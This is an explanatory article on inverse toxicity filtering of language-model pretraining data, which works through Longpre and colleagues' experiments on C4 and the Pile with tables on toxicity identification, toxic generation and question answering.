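# Inverse toxicity filtering: removing the least toxic text from a pretraining corpus and what it does to a language model

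## How pretraining text is scored for toxicity, and what it means to invert the filter

An inverse toxicity filter removes the documents in a pretraining corpus that a classifier rates least toxic, so the remaining text is on average ruder and more abusive than the full corpus. Developers who filter for toxicity usually remove the most toxic documents instead. The case for the inverse filter rests largely on a single model, one of 28 that Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained on different sets of text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. That model was better at recognising toxic language, but it also wrote more of it.

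Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Developers run a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions or to refuse some of them, but most of what the model learns about language and the world, including insults, comes from the pretraining corpus.

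Two public English corpora, C4 and the Pile, recur in this research. C4 is cleaned web text from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The version that Longpre and colleagues used has 226 billion tokens. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code, court filings and research papers. Both are too large for people to read, so software selects the text, usually by whole document. It gives each web page or book one score and keeps or removes all of it, so it cannot remove a single brutal chapter from a novel and keep the rest.

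Some filters use no classifier, such as the one for the original C4, which removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. Longpre and colleagues skipped this step in their own copy. Many developers also apply a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles a reference set such as Wikipedia and books. A page that passes one of these filters can still fail the other.

### What a toxicity score estimates

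Most of this work uses the Perspective API as its classifier. Perspective is a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also returns scores for insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and sexual content.

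Jigsaw built Perspective API for comment sections and trained it mainly on comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a version trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, a small model pretrained on an equal mixture of web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then trained on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. A pretraining filter also applies the tool to text unlike comments, such as patents, recipes and novels.

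The model learned to predict how annotators react. Perspective's developer documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 because eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic. A single score averages over readers who differ in what they consider toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+.

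Perspective scores text by its tone, which is an imperfect guide to harm. When MIT Technology Review tried an early version, "Trump sucks" scored 96 percent and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21 percent. Later versions are better, but the definition of toxicity still depends on tone, so it can miss a calm falsehood about a group of people. Perspective also tends to score text too high when it is written in African-American English or merely names a minority group.

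Researchers disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues treated it as one because Jigsaw calibrates the model's raw output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a survey of 241 papers that use or study the tool, object that Jigsaw normalises scores against a set that is half toxic and half harmless, which no real corpus resembles. On such a set, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a text is toxic. If only 4 texts in 100 are toxic and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 4 × 4/96, or one to six, which is a probability of about 14 percent. A threshold of 0.5 therefore marks a place in a ranking, not the point at which a web page becomes more likely toxic than not, and the person building the filter has to decide where to cut. Jigsaw's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

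Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation. The average document has 2,592 characters in C4 and 6,154 in the Pile. Unless a developer splits documents before scoring them, the score for a C4 document of average length is based on only about the first fifth of its text.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not have ground truth" and that "toxic" in their study means only that a document triggered the classifier. The word has the same limited meaning for any filter.

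### The two filters

Write *s(d)* for the toxicity score of document *d*, and *T* for the threshold. Then:

- the ordinary toxicity filter keeps every document with *s(d)* ≤ *T*;
- the inverse toxicity filter keeps every document with *s(d)* ≥ *T*.

Here is an invented corpus of ten documents, with an ordinary filter set at 0.5 and an inverse filter set at 0.06.

| Document | *s(d)* | Ordinary filter, *T* = 0.5 | Inverse filter, *T* = 0.06 |
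|---|---|---|---|
| Bus timetable | 0.01 | keeps | removes |
| Pancake recipe | 0.02 | keeps | removes |
| Encyclopedia entry on glaciers | 0.03 | keeps | removes |
| Council minutes | 0.05 | keeps | removes |
| Film review | 0.09 | keeps | keeps |
| Report of a murder trial | 0.18 | keeps | keeps |
| Forum quarrel about tax | 0.34 | keeps | keeps |
| Chapter of a crime novel | 0.52 | removes | keeps |
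| Thread of insults | 0.78 | removes | keeps |
| Post full of slurs | 0.96 | removes | keeps |

The ten documents have a mean score of 0.30, and three of them score above 0.5. The ordinary filter leaves seven documents with a mean of 0.10, none of them above 0.5. The inverse filter leaves six, with a mean of 0.48, and half of them score above 0.5.

An inverse toxicity filter discards the least toxic text in a corpus and keeps the rest. It removes text such as timetables and recipes, and keeps text containing slurs. The phrase "a filter for the least toxic text" can be misread to mean that the filter keeps such text, as a search filter keeps what the user asked for.

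How much text the inverse filter removes depends on its threshold, which can be set anywhere. Longpre and colleagues set theirs at 0.06, which kept 92 percent of C4. At the ordinary filter's threshold of 0.5, the inverse filter would keep only abusive text, which in the table means the last three documents.

The share of toxic text rises because the filter shrinks the corpus, not because it adds toxic text. If toxic documents make up a fraction *p* of the corpus, and the filter removes a fraction *r* that contains none of them, the new share is *p*/(1 − *r*). In the table, that is 0.3/0.6, or one half. Removing 8 percent of C4 multiplied the share of toxic text by 1/0.92, a relative increase of only about 9 percent. This intervention was mild, and it was not specific to abuse, since the share of everything else above the cutoff, such as film reviews and trial reports, grew in the same proportion.

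### Recognising toxic text and producing it

A change in the corpus can affect two abilities that are easy to confuse. Toxicity identification is how well a model tells toxic text from harmless text, and toxic generation is how often it continues a prompt with toxic text.

A company that moderates a forum needs a model that can identify toxic text. The model flags users' posts for a human moderator and may never publish a sentence of its own, so a tendency to swear doesn't matter to the company. The maker of a chatbot or an autocomplete tool worries about generation, because customers see whatever the model writes. Many products need a model that can identify toxic text and also avoid writing it. A chatbot that cannot tell when a user is being abusive, or when a question about a slur is sincere, will handle those conversations badly. Exposure to toxic text could plausibly improve a model's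 ability both to identify it and to generate it, since a model that has learned what abuse looks like has also learned how to continue it. Whether training can improve one ability without the other is an empirical question, and researchers test the two in quite different ways.

### Testing identification

To test how well each pretrained model could identify toxic text, Longpre and colleagues first finetuned it. Finetuning is a short further round of training, in this case 10,000 steps on texts with labels such as "hate" or "not hate". They then tested the model on labelled texts it had not been trained on. Because every model was finetuned the same way, they attribute systematic differences in the results to pretraining.

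The alternative to finetuning is to prompt the model, asking it whether a comment is hateful without any extra training. A finetuned score measures how well pretraining prepared a model to learn the task from examples, while a prompted score measures what the model can do unaided, which is closer to how many people now use large models. Longpre and colleagues chose finetuning as the better fit for models of 1.5 billion parameters, and their identification results hold for that setting.

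The first of their three datasets came from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront. Three paid annotators per post judged, among other things, whether it could offend anyone. They agreed on offensiveness 76 percent of the time, so a model has to match a fair number of labels that annotators disagreed on.

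DynaHate was designed to be harder. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write entries that would fool a hate-speech classifier, retrained the classifier on those entries, and repeated this over four rounds. The 41,255 entries include pairs in which a small edit flips the label, for instance by changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. A model can't reliably label such pairs by counting bad words. Longpre and colleagues tested on the last two rounds, for which the annotators drew on real hateful posts.

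The third dataset, ToxiGen, focuses on hate expressed without bad words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. About 98 percent contain no slur or swearword. Perspective rates some of the toxic statements as harmless and flags some of the benign ones.

So the datasets test offensiveness, hate and implied stereotypes respectively, and Longpre and colleagues average over them to get one identification score.

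The measure on each is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a model scores three hateful posts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless posts at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, the hateful post scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC-ROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

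The ROC curve plots the share of hateful posts caught against the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged as the threshold drops from 1 to 0. The area under that curve equals the pairwise figure. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. This makes AUC-ROC a fair way to compare models, though a moderator still has to pick a threshold and accept the errors that result.

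### Testing generation

Generation tests use the base model without finetuning. Researchers give the model the start of a text and score its continuation with Perspective. A continuation that scores 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic. With OpenAI's GPT-2, this happened for 48 percent of the harmless prompts and 88 percent of the toxic ones. Counting this way can produce a high percentage even when few continuations are toxic. If every continuation had an independent 2.6 percent chance of being toxic, 25 attempts would produce the same 48 percent. The Google paper *GLaM* (2021) also found that the toxicity of a model's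 continuations closely follows that of the prompt, which is a good reason to report the two groups of prompts separately, as Longpre and colleagues do.

Their other generation test, RepBias, comes from Google's work on its PaLM model and uses template prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. Longpre and colleagues drew 50 continuations for each prompt and averaged the share that were toxic. RepBias therefore measures how often continuations are toxic, rather than whether at least one is. Despite its name, the overall score does not compare groups, so a model that is equally toxic about every group could score the same as one that is toxic mainly about one religion.

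These experiments use Perspective both to select the training text and to score what the model writes. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because an error in the classifier affects the training text and then goes unnoticed in the evaluation. With an inverse filter, a rise in toxic generation shows at least that the model writes more text that Perspective scores highly, which may differ somewhat from what a human reader would object to. This problem affects the identification tests less, because their labels come from human annotators or, in most of ToxiGen, from the kind of prompt used to generate the statement.

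Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective over time without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Toxicity scores for generated text are therefore hard to compare across years. Researchers will soon be unable to rescore old outputs with Perspective, because the service shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

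## Removing toxic text at increasing strength: results on C4 and the Pile

Longpre and colleagues measured the effects of filters by training 28 models from scratch, changing one thing about the training text each time. They varied the age of the web pages, the strength of a quality filter, and which source they left out of the Pile. For the toxicity experiments, they applied an ordinary toxicity filter to C4 and the Pile at five thresholds. The mildest, 0.95, removes only the highest-scoring documents, and the strictest, 0.3, removes well over a third of the text. They also tested the banned-word filter from the original C4.

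Each model has 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 88,064 steps. Each step processes 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, so a run covers about 185 billion tokens. The run length stays the same no matter how much text the filter removes, so a model that reaches the end of its corpus repeats the text.

The researchers also tested question answering. They finetuned each model for 50,000 steps on the Natural Questions dataset, then tested it on 27 datasets from different fields.

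Pretraining is expensive, and Longpre and colleagues trained one model per filter setting. Without repeat runs, it is hard to know how much two models trained on identical text would differ. They also could not release the models or the code, so nobody else can test the models further.

### Toxic generation and identification

The table shows the percentage change in each summary score relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The share of text kept is measured in tokens, not documents.

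| Filter | C4: text kept | C4: identification | C4: toxic generation | Pile: text kept | Pile: identification | Pile: toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| *T* = 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| *T* = 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| *T* = 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
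| *T* = 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Banned words | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

Each summary score is an average of relative changes. For example, at *T* = 0.3 on C4, AUC-ROC (multiplied by 100 here) fell from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, a relative change of −2.0 percent. The change was −1.0 percent on ToxiGen, −7.8 percent on the third round of DynaHate and −10.2 percent on the fourth. The summary score is the mean of these four changes, −5.2 percent, and DynaHate counts twice because its two rounds are included separately.

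The generation score averages the relative changes in three measures. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 84.6 to 55.0 percent, a drop of 35 percent. For harmless prompts, the share fell from 41.8 to 19.8 percent, a drop of 53 percent. RepBias had the smallest absolute values but contributes most to the score of −52.1, because it fell from 3.9 to 1.2 percent, a drop of 69 percent.

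The filter's relative effects on toxic generation and on identification are not directly comparable, even though the first is ten times as large. Guessing earns an AUC-ROC of 50, so a good model's score cannot fall very far in relative terms. The error rate is a better measure of the harm. Averaged over the four test sets, the share of pairs in which the model ranked the harmless text above the toxic one rose from 11.1 to 15.7 percent at *T* = 0.3, an increase of about two fifths, and to 12.5 percent at *T* = 0.7, an increase of about one eighth.

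Most of the loss at *T* = 0.3 on C4 comes from DynaHate. Without it, the average would be −1.5 percent. ToxiGen scores hardly moved at any threshold, probably because a filter built on Perspective misses much of the hateful text that contains no slurs or swearwords.

The mildest filter (*T* = 0.95) removed the most toxic 2.3 percent of C4 and had no measurable effect on toxic generation, probably because plenty of toxic text remained. Documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 make up 24.2 percent of C4's text before filtering and 22.4 percent after it. At *T* = 0.7 their share falls to about 12 percent, and at *T* = 0.5 it is zero by definition.

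Even then, the *T* = 0.5 model wrote something toxic at least once for 30 percent of harmless prompts and 65 percent of toxic ones. A document with a modest overall toxicity score can still contain a vicious sentence, and a toxic prompt makes a toxic continuation more likely. Filtering at these strengths makes toxic output rarer, but repeated attempts will still produce some.

Longpre and colleagues give 95 percent confidence intervals for RepBias only. On both corpora, the filtered model's interval first stops overlapping the unfiltered model's at *T* = 0.7. On C4, the scores at that threshold are 2.4 ± 0.5 and 3.9 ± 0.7, respectively. These intervals cannot include variation between training runs, because each setting was run only once.

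The banned-word filter removed more text than the classifier to get similar results. On the Pile, it performed about the same as the classifier at *T* = 0.5 but removed 29 percent of the text, compared with the classifier's 19 percent. On C4, it performed like the classifier at *T* = 0.7 but removed about 50 percent more text. The filter probably removed so much extra text on the Pile because longer documents are more likely to contain a banned word.

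The classifier also worked less well on the Pile. At *T* = 0.3 it removed nearly the same share of text from both corpora, yet toxic generation fell by 31 percent on the Pile and 52 percent on C4. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the gap. Perspective's 501-character limit may be one reason. If the researchers submitted whole documents, the filter would have missed any toxic text past the limit, and this could have happened more often on the Pile because its documents are longer.

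### How much of this could be noise

Some changes in the scores are hard to attribute to filtering. On the Pile, the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic output fell to 80.4 percent at *T* = 0.9, then rose to 83.3 percent at the stricter *T* = 0.7.

In the results for the quality filters, Longpre and colleagues list the unfiltered C4 model a second time with different scores. It scores 93.1 instead of 91.2 on Social Bias Frames, and 87.4 instead of 89.0 on the third round of DynaHate. They do not say whether they pretrained the model again or only finetuned it again. Either way, a difference of one or two points on a single dataset means little.

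The averages look steadier. Against this second baseline, the identification loss on C4 would be 1.4 percent instead of 1.6 percent at *T* = 0.7, and 5.1 percent instead of 5.2 percent at *T* = 0.3.

All twelve filtered models in the table did worse at identification than their unfiltered counterpart. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent comparisons, because the six models on each corpus share one baseline, and a lucky unfiltered run would make every filter look harmful. But the loss generally grows as the filter gets stricter, and it does so on two corpora with separate baselines. The loss is therefore probably real, though the figure for any one threshold could easily be off by several tenths of a percent. The drop in toxic generation is far too large and regular to be noise.

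### Question answering

Toxicity filters also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues report this for C4 only. The contrast sets in the table below are existing test questions that people edited to make them harder.

| Type of question | *T* = 0.95 | *T* = 0.9 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
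| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Contrast sets | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −2.7 |

These figures come from the full results in the appendix. A shorter table in the main text of the published version gives the average at *T* = 0.5 as −2.7. That number and the contrast-set number beside it match the appendix's *T* = 0.3 row, so both are probably copying errors.

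The losses are mostly on questions about Wikipedia, web and biomedical text, and are very small on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues' 2023 preprint has one more category, a dataset of questions about books and stories, with a loss of 1.4 percent at *T* = 0.3.

Individual results in the table are not very reliable. For example, when the researchers removed Wikipedia, which makes up only 2 percent of the Pile's text, the score on contrast sets rose by 7.2 percent for no obvious reason. The average is more reliable because it falls at every step from *T* = 0.95 to *T* = 0.3.

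### What the filter removes along with the abuse

Models trained with toxic text removed get worse at questions about Wikipedia articles, perhaps partly because documents with high toxicity scores differ from the rest of the corpus in length and content. Longpre and colleagues found that these documents are 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile, where they average more than 21,000 characters. They are also about four to five times as profane and as sexually explicit as the average document.

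Because toxic documents are longer than average, filtering them out removes a larger share of the text than of the documents. If the C4 documents scoring above 0.5 are 2.5 times the average length, the 24 percent of text they hold comes from only about one document in ten.

Documents with high toxicity scores also rate slightly better than average for quality, by a factor of 1.2 in C4 and 1.1 in the Pile. Longpre and colleagues point to books as an explanation. Novels are carefully edited but can contain swearing, sex and murder. The Pile's books have 3.5 times its average toxicity score and about four times its average profanity and sexual content, but their measured quality is nearly twice the average.

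Books score well on quality partly because the reference set for the quality score includes books. The explanation also fits the Pile better than C4, which consists of web pages. Long stories posted online may have the same effect in C4, but the researchers did not check. Still, a strict toxicity filter evidently removes a good deal of long, coherent prose that is useful for training for reasons unrelated to its profanity.

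### Whether the losses come from having less text

A filtered corpus is smaller, and this alone might make a model worse. Longpre and colleagues write that the loss in question-answering performance "may be due to the overall decrease in training data".

A shortage of data cannot explain the losses from the milder filters, because a training run uses only about 185 billion tokens. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion, and filtering at *T* = 0.7 leaves 194 billion. Both models therefore trained without repeating any tokens, yet the filtered one lost 1.6 percent in identification and 1.3 percent in question answering.

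At *T* = 0.5, 171 billion tokens remain, so the run repeats about 14 billion. At *T* = 0.3, only 137 billion remain, and about a quarter of the training tokens are repeats. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same text for varying numbers of passes. They found that a token in a second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Even at the low end, the 48 billion repeated tokens at *T* = 0.3 would be worth 41 billion fresh ones, leaving the model short by about 3 percent of its training data.

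Chai and Xiong mostly used smaller models than these, and they measured how well the models predict unseen text, not how well they classify hate speech. But an older result with larger models is consistent with theirs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared two models of 8.7 billion parameters, one trained four times over 44 billion tokens and the other once over 178 billion. The repetition was far heavier than any toxicity filter caused here, yet the model trained on repeated text ended with a loss (prediction error) only 0.5 percent higher.

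Some newer work finds that discarding text can make a model worse. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a model trained on unfiltered text without repeats beat one that repeated strictly filtered text, though a moderate filter was probably better than either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best on web text without the standard filters. However, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that several passes over a well-filtered corpus beat one pass over a weaker one, unless too little distinct text remained. All three papers studied general cleaning and quality filters, and the first tested up to 32 passes. They give reason to expect strict filtering to hurt models when text is scarce, but text was not scarce in the C4 experiments.

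The Pile offers a more direct test, because Longpre and colleagues also removed its sources one at a time.

| Source removed from the Pile | Text kept | Identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social (chat logs, subtitles, emails) | 98.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 97.9% | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Books | 93.1% | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 93.1% | −1.5 | −5.2 |
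| Legal | 91.0% | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Academic | 87.1% | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 85.1% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 80.9% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Common Crawl | 73.1% | −1.9 | −2.1 |

Removing code and applying the toxicity filter at *T* = 0.5 each leave 127 billion tokens, but identification rose by 0.2 percent without code and fell by 1.6 percent with the filter. Removing books, which are only 7 percent of the text, lowered it by 1.3 percent. So the kind of text matters much more than the amount, at least for identification. The sources whose removal lowered identification were books and the two collections of web pages, which also contain much of the Pile's toxic text.

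However, removing a whole source is a less efficient way to make a model less toxic than filtering by toxicity. Dropping all the books cut toxic generation by 6.2 percent, while the filter at *T* = 0.9 cut it by 9.2 percent and removed less than half as much text, taken from every source.

The amount of text removed is also a poor predictor of how question-answering scores change. Removing code from the Pile lowered the average score by 0.2 percent, while removing books lowered it by 2.8 percent. On C4, a quality filter that kept only 46 percent of the text raised the average by 0.9 percent, while an inverse quality filter that removed the 27 percent with the highest measured quality lowered it by 3.3 percent.

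This leaves open whether models answer questions worse because they were trained on less toxic text or because the filter also removes good prose. The second seems more likely. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of text from the abusive forum 4chan while keeping the number of training tokens equal. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent when it made up a fifth of the data. But guessing scores 25 percent on that exam, so these models' scores had little room to fall. A cleaner test would remove documents that match the toxic ones in length and measured quality but have low toxicity scores, and none of the 28 models was trained on data filtered that way.

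## The inverse filter on C4: reported benefits, costs and how firm they are

Longpre and colleagues trained one model on C4 with the toxicity filter inverted, removing every document that scored below 0.06 for toxicity and keeping 92.2 percent of the text. They otherwise treated this model like the rest. They tried no other threshold and did not run the inverse filter on the Pile, so the direct evidence on inverse toxicity filtering comes from a single run.

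### What the model gained and lost

The first four rows give AUC-ROC multiplied by 100. The last two give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | Inverse filter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 93.2 | +2.2% |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 91.4 | +0.3% |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 90.0 | +1.1% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 85.7 | +1.8% |
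| Toxic prompts | 84.6% | 87.8% | +3.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 41.8% | 49.6% | +18.7% |

The inverse model averages 90.1 on the four identification scores, up from 88.9 for the unfiltered model, and the summary score rose by 1.4 percent. The unfiltered model ranked the harmless text above the toxic one in 11.1 percent of pairs, compared with 9.9 percent for the inverse model, so the filter prevented about one mistake in nine. The ToxiGen score hardly changed, as with the ordinary filters.

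The summary score for toxic generation rose by 15.6 percent, partly because of RepBias, where the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The clearest change is on harmless prompts. With 25 continuations per prompt, the inverse model produced at least one toxic continuation for half of these prompts, compared with about two fifths for the unfiltered model. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would be 2.1 percent for the unfiltered model and 2.7 percent for the inverse one, an increase of about a quarter. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives 7.2 and 8.1 percent, an increase of about an eighth. These figures are rough because prompts differ, but the filter seems to have increased toxicity proportionally more on harmless prompts than on toxic ones.

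The inverse filter improved question answering by 1.6 percent on average, while every ordinary toxicity filter except the mildest lowered it. The next table compares the result with that of the mildest quality filter, which removed a similar amount of text.

| Type of question | Inverse toxicity filter (92% kept) | Quality filter, *T* = 0.975 (91% kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +0.4 | +1.2 |
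| Web | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Biomedical | +0.7 | +6.1 |
| Academic | +4.9 | +6.4 |
| Common sense | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| Contrast sets | +2.7 | +6.1 |
| Average | +1.6 | +2.7 |

The averages are lower than the mean of the six categories, apparently because they count each dataset once and 11 of the 27 datasets are Wikipedia questions. The main text of the published paper gives an average of 1.7 percent for the inverse filter. Longpre and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives the same average, which includes a dataset of questions about books where the inverse model gained 3.8 percent.

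The inverse filter's gain of 1.6 percent is not much larger than the chance variation in these averages. The four quality filters raised the average by 2.7, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.9 percent, from mildest to strictest. This uneven pattern suggests that the result of a single run can easily be a point too high or too low. The inverse filter probably didn't harm question answering and may have helped a little.

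### How much more toxic text the model read

The paper gives no token count for the inverse filter, but the 92.2 percent is in the same column as the ordinary filters' figures, so it almost certainly refers to tokens too.

The filter may have removed a somewhat larger share of documents than of text, because the low-toxicity documents that Longpre and colleagues describe in C4 are only 0.8 times the average length. That group is far broader than the documents scoring below 0.06, but if the same ratio applies to them, the filter removed about one document in ten.

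Removing 7.8 percent of the tokens gives the remaining text 8.5 percent more weight. The ordinary filters' results show how much text lies above each threshold, so we can use them to work out how the removal changes the make-up of the corpus.

| Text scoring above | Share of unfiltered C4 | Share after the inverse filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 15.4% |
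| 0.9 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The filtered corpus still has about 208 billion tokens, more than a training run uses, so neither model trained on repeated text. The additional toxic text in the inverse run came from documents that the unfiltered run did not use. If the researchers shuffled the corpus, a document that the filter kept had an 82 percent chance of appearing in the unfiltered run and an 89 percent chance of appearing in the inverse run.

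The inverse model was trained on 14.4 billion fewer tokens of the cleanest text. Nearly three quarters of the replacement text, 10.6 billion tokens, came from documents scoring between 0.06 and 0.5, such as film reviews and trial reports. The other 3.8 billion tokens came from documents scoring above 0.5.

This is a small change to have caused the effects above. The ordinary filters show roughly how much a model responds to such changes. At *T* = 0.7, the share of text scoring above 0.5 fell by 12.5 percentage points, and the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell by 7 points. At that rate, the inverse filter's 2-point rise in toxic text should have raised the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation by about 1 point, but that share rose by 7.8 points. The identification score should have risen by about 0.3 percent, but it rose by 1.4 percent.

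### Why so small a change might matter

The Pile experiments give little support to the obvious explanation for the inverse filter's effects, which is that the model read more toxic text and so learned more about it. Some of the sources that Longpre and colleagues removed are less toxic than average, so removing them raises the share of toxic text, as the inverse filter does. Biomedical papers have 0.7 times the Pile's average toxicity score. Removing them gives the remaining text 17.5 percent more weight, twice the increase from the inverse filter on C4, but toxicity identification and toxic generation both fell by 0.2 percent. Court filings and patents are equally clean. Removing them gives the rest 10 percent more weight, and identification fell by 0.4 percent while toxic generation rose by 0.8 percent.

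So giving toxic text more weight does little by itself, at least on the Pile. It may matter which clean text the filter removes. Biomedical abstracts differ so much from forum posts that a model can learn what follows one without learning much about what follows the other. The clean documents in C4 are web pages, and so are the sources of the harmless test prompts. From those clean pages, a model learns that an ordinary opening usually leads to an ordinary continuation. A model that has read fewer of them might produce abusive text more often after a neutral opening.

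The result for Wikipedia fits this idea. Wikipedia makes up only 2 percent of the Pile's text, but removing it raised the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 45.4 to 49.4 percent, while the share for toxic prompts stayed at 89 percent. (Another table in the paper gives the starting figure as 44.4, probably a misprint.) The inverse filter on C4 also affected harmless prompts more than toxic ones. But removing Wikipedia slightly lowered toxicity identification, so the loss of clean counterexamples can explain only the increase in toxic output.

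The gain in identification may come from text with middling toxicity scores. The identification tests all involve statements that people make about other people. Documents scoring below 0.06 are probably rich in specifications, recipes and timetables, which contain few such statements, while documents just above the cutoff include reviews, arguments and news. If that is right, a model could learn to recognise abuse by reading more about people in general, without reading more abuse. A developer could test this by removing the same documents, then removing enough of those above 0.5 to return them to 24.2 percent of the text. If the gain remained, the developer could get it without training the model on a larger share of toxic text.

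The inverse filter may also act as a quality filter. Pages with extremely low toxicity scores may be parts lists or boilerplate, and removing them could help a model in many ways. There is some support for this in the results of the strictest quality filter, *T* = 0.7, which raised identification by 1.8 percent, toxic generation by 9.6 percent and question answering by 0.9 percent. The inverse toxicity filter also raised all three. In the question-answering table, both filters helped most with academic questions, but the quality filter helped nearly as much with biomedical ones, where the inverse filter made little difference.

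However, the low-toxicity documents in C4 have average measured quality. But that group again includes far more than the documents below the 0.06 cutoff, and Longpre and colleagues do not describe the removed documents separately. C4 is public, so anyone with access to Perspective could examine the removed documents. The quality classifier belongs to Google, so outsiders would need a substitute to measure their quality.

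These explanations can all be partly true. No one has trained a model specifically to test any of them, and a developer's choice of filter would depend on which one they accept.

### Two unfiltered baselines and a quality filter that does as well

The table below sets both listings of the unfiltered C4 model beside the inverse model and the models trained with quality filters.

| Training text | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Average |
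|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, first listing | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 88.9 |
| Unfiltered, second listing | 93.1 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| Inverse toxicity filter | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Quality filter, *T* = 0.975 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| Quality filter, *T* = 0.95 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Quality filter, *T* = 0.9 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 85.9 | 89.8 |
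| Quality filter, *T* = 0.7 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Inverse quality filter | 91.8 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 87.9 |

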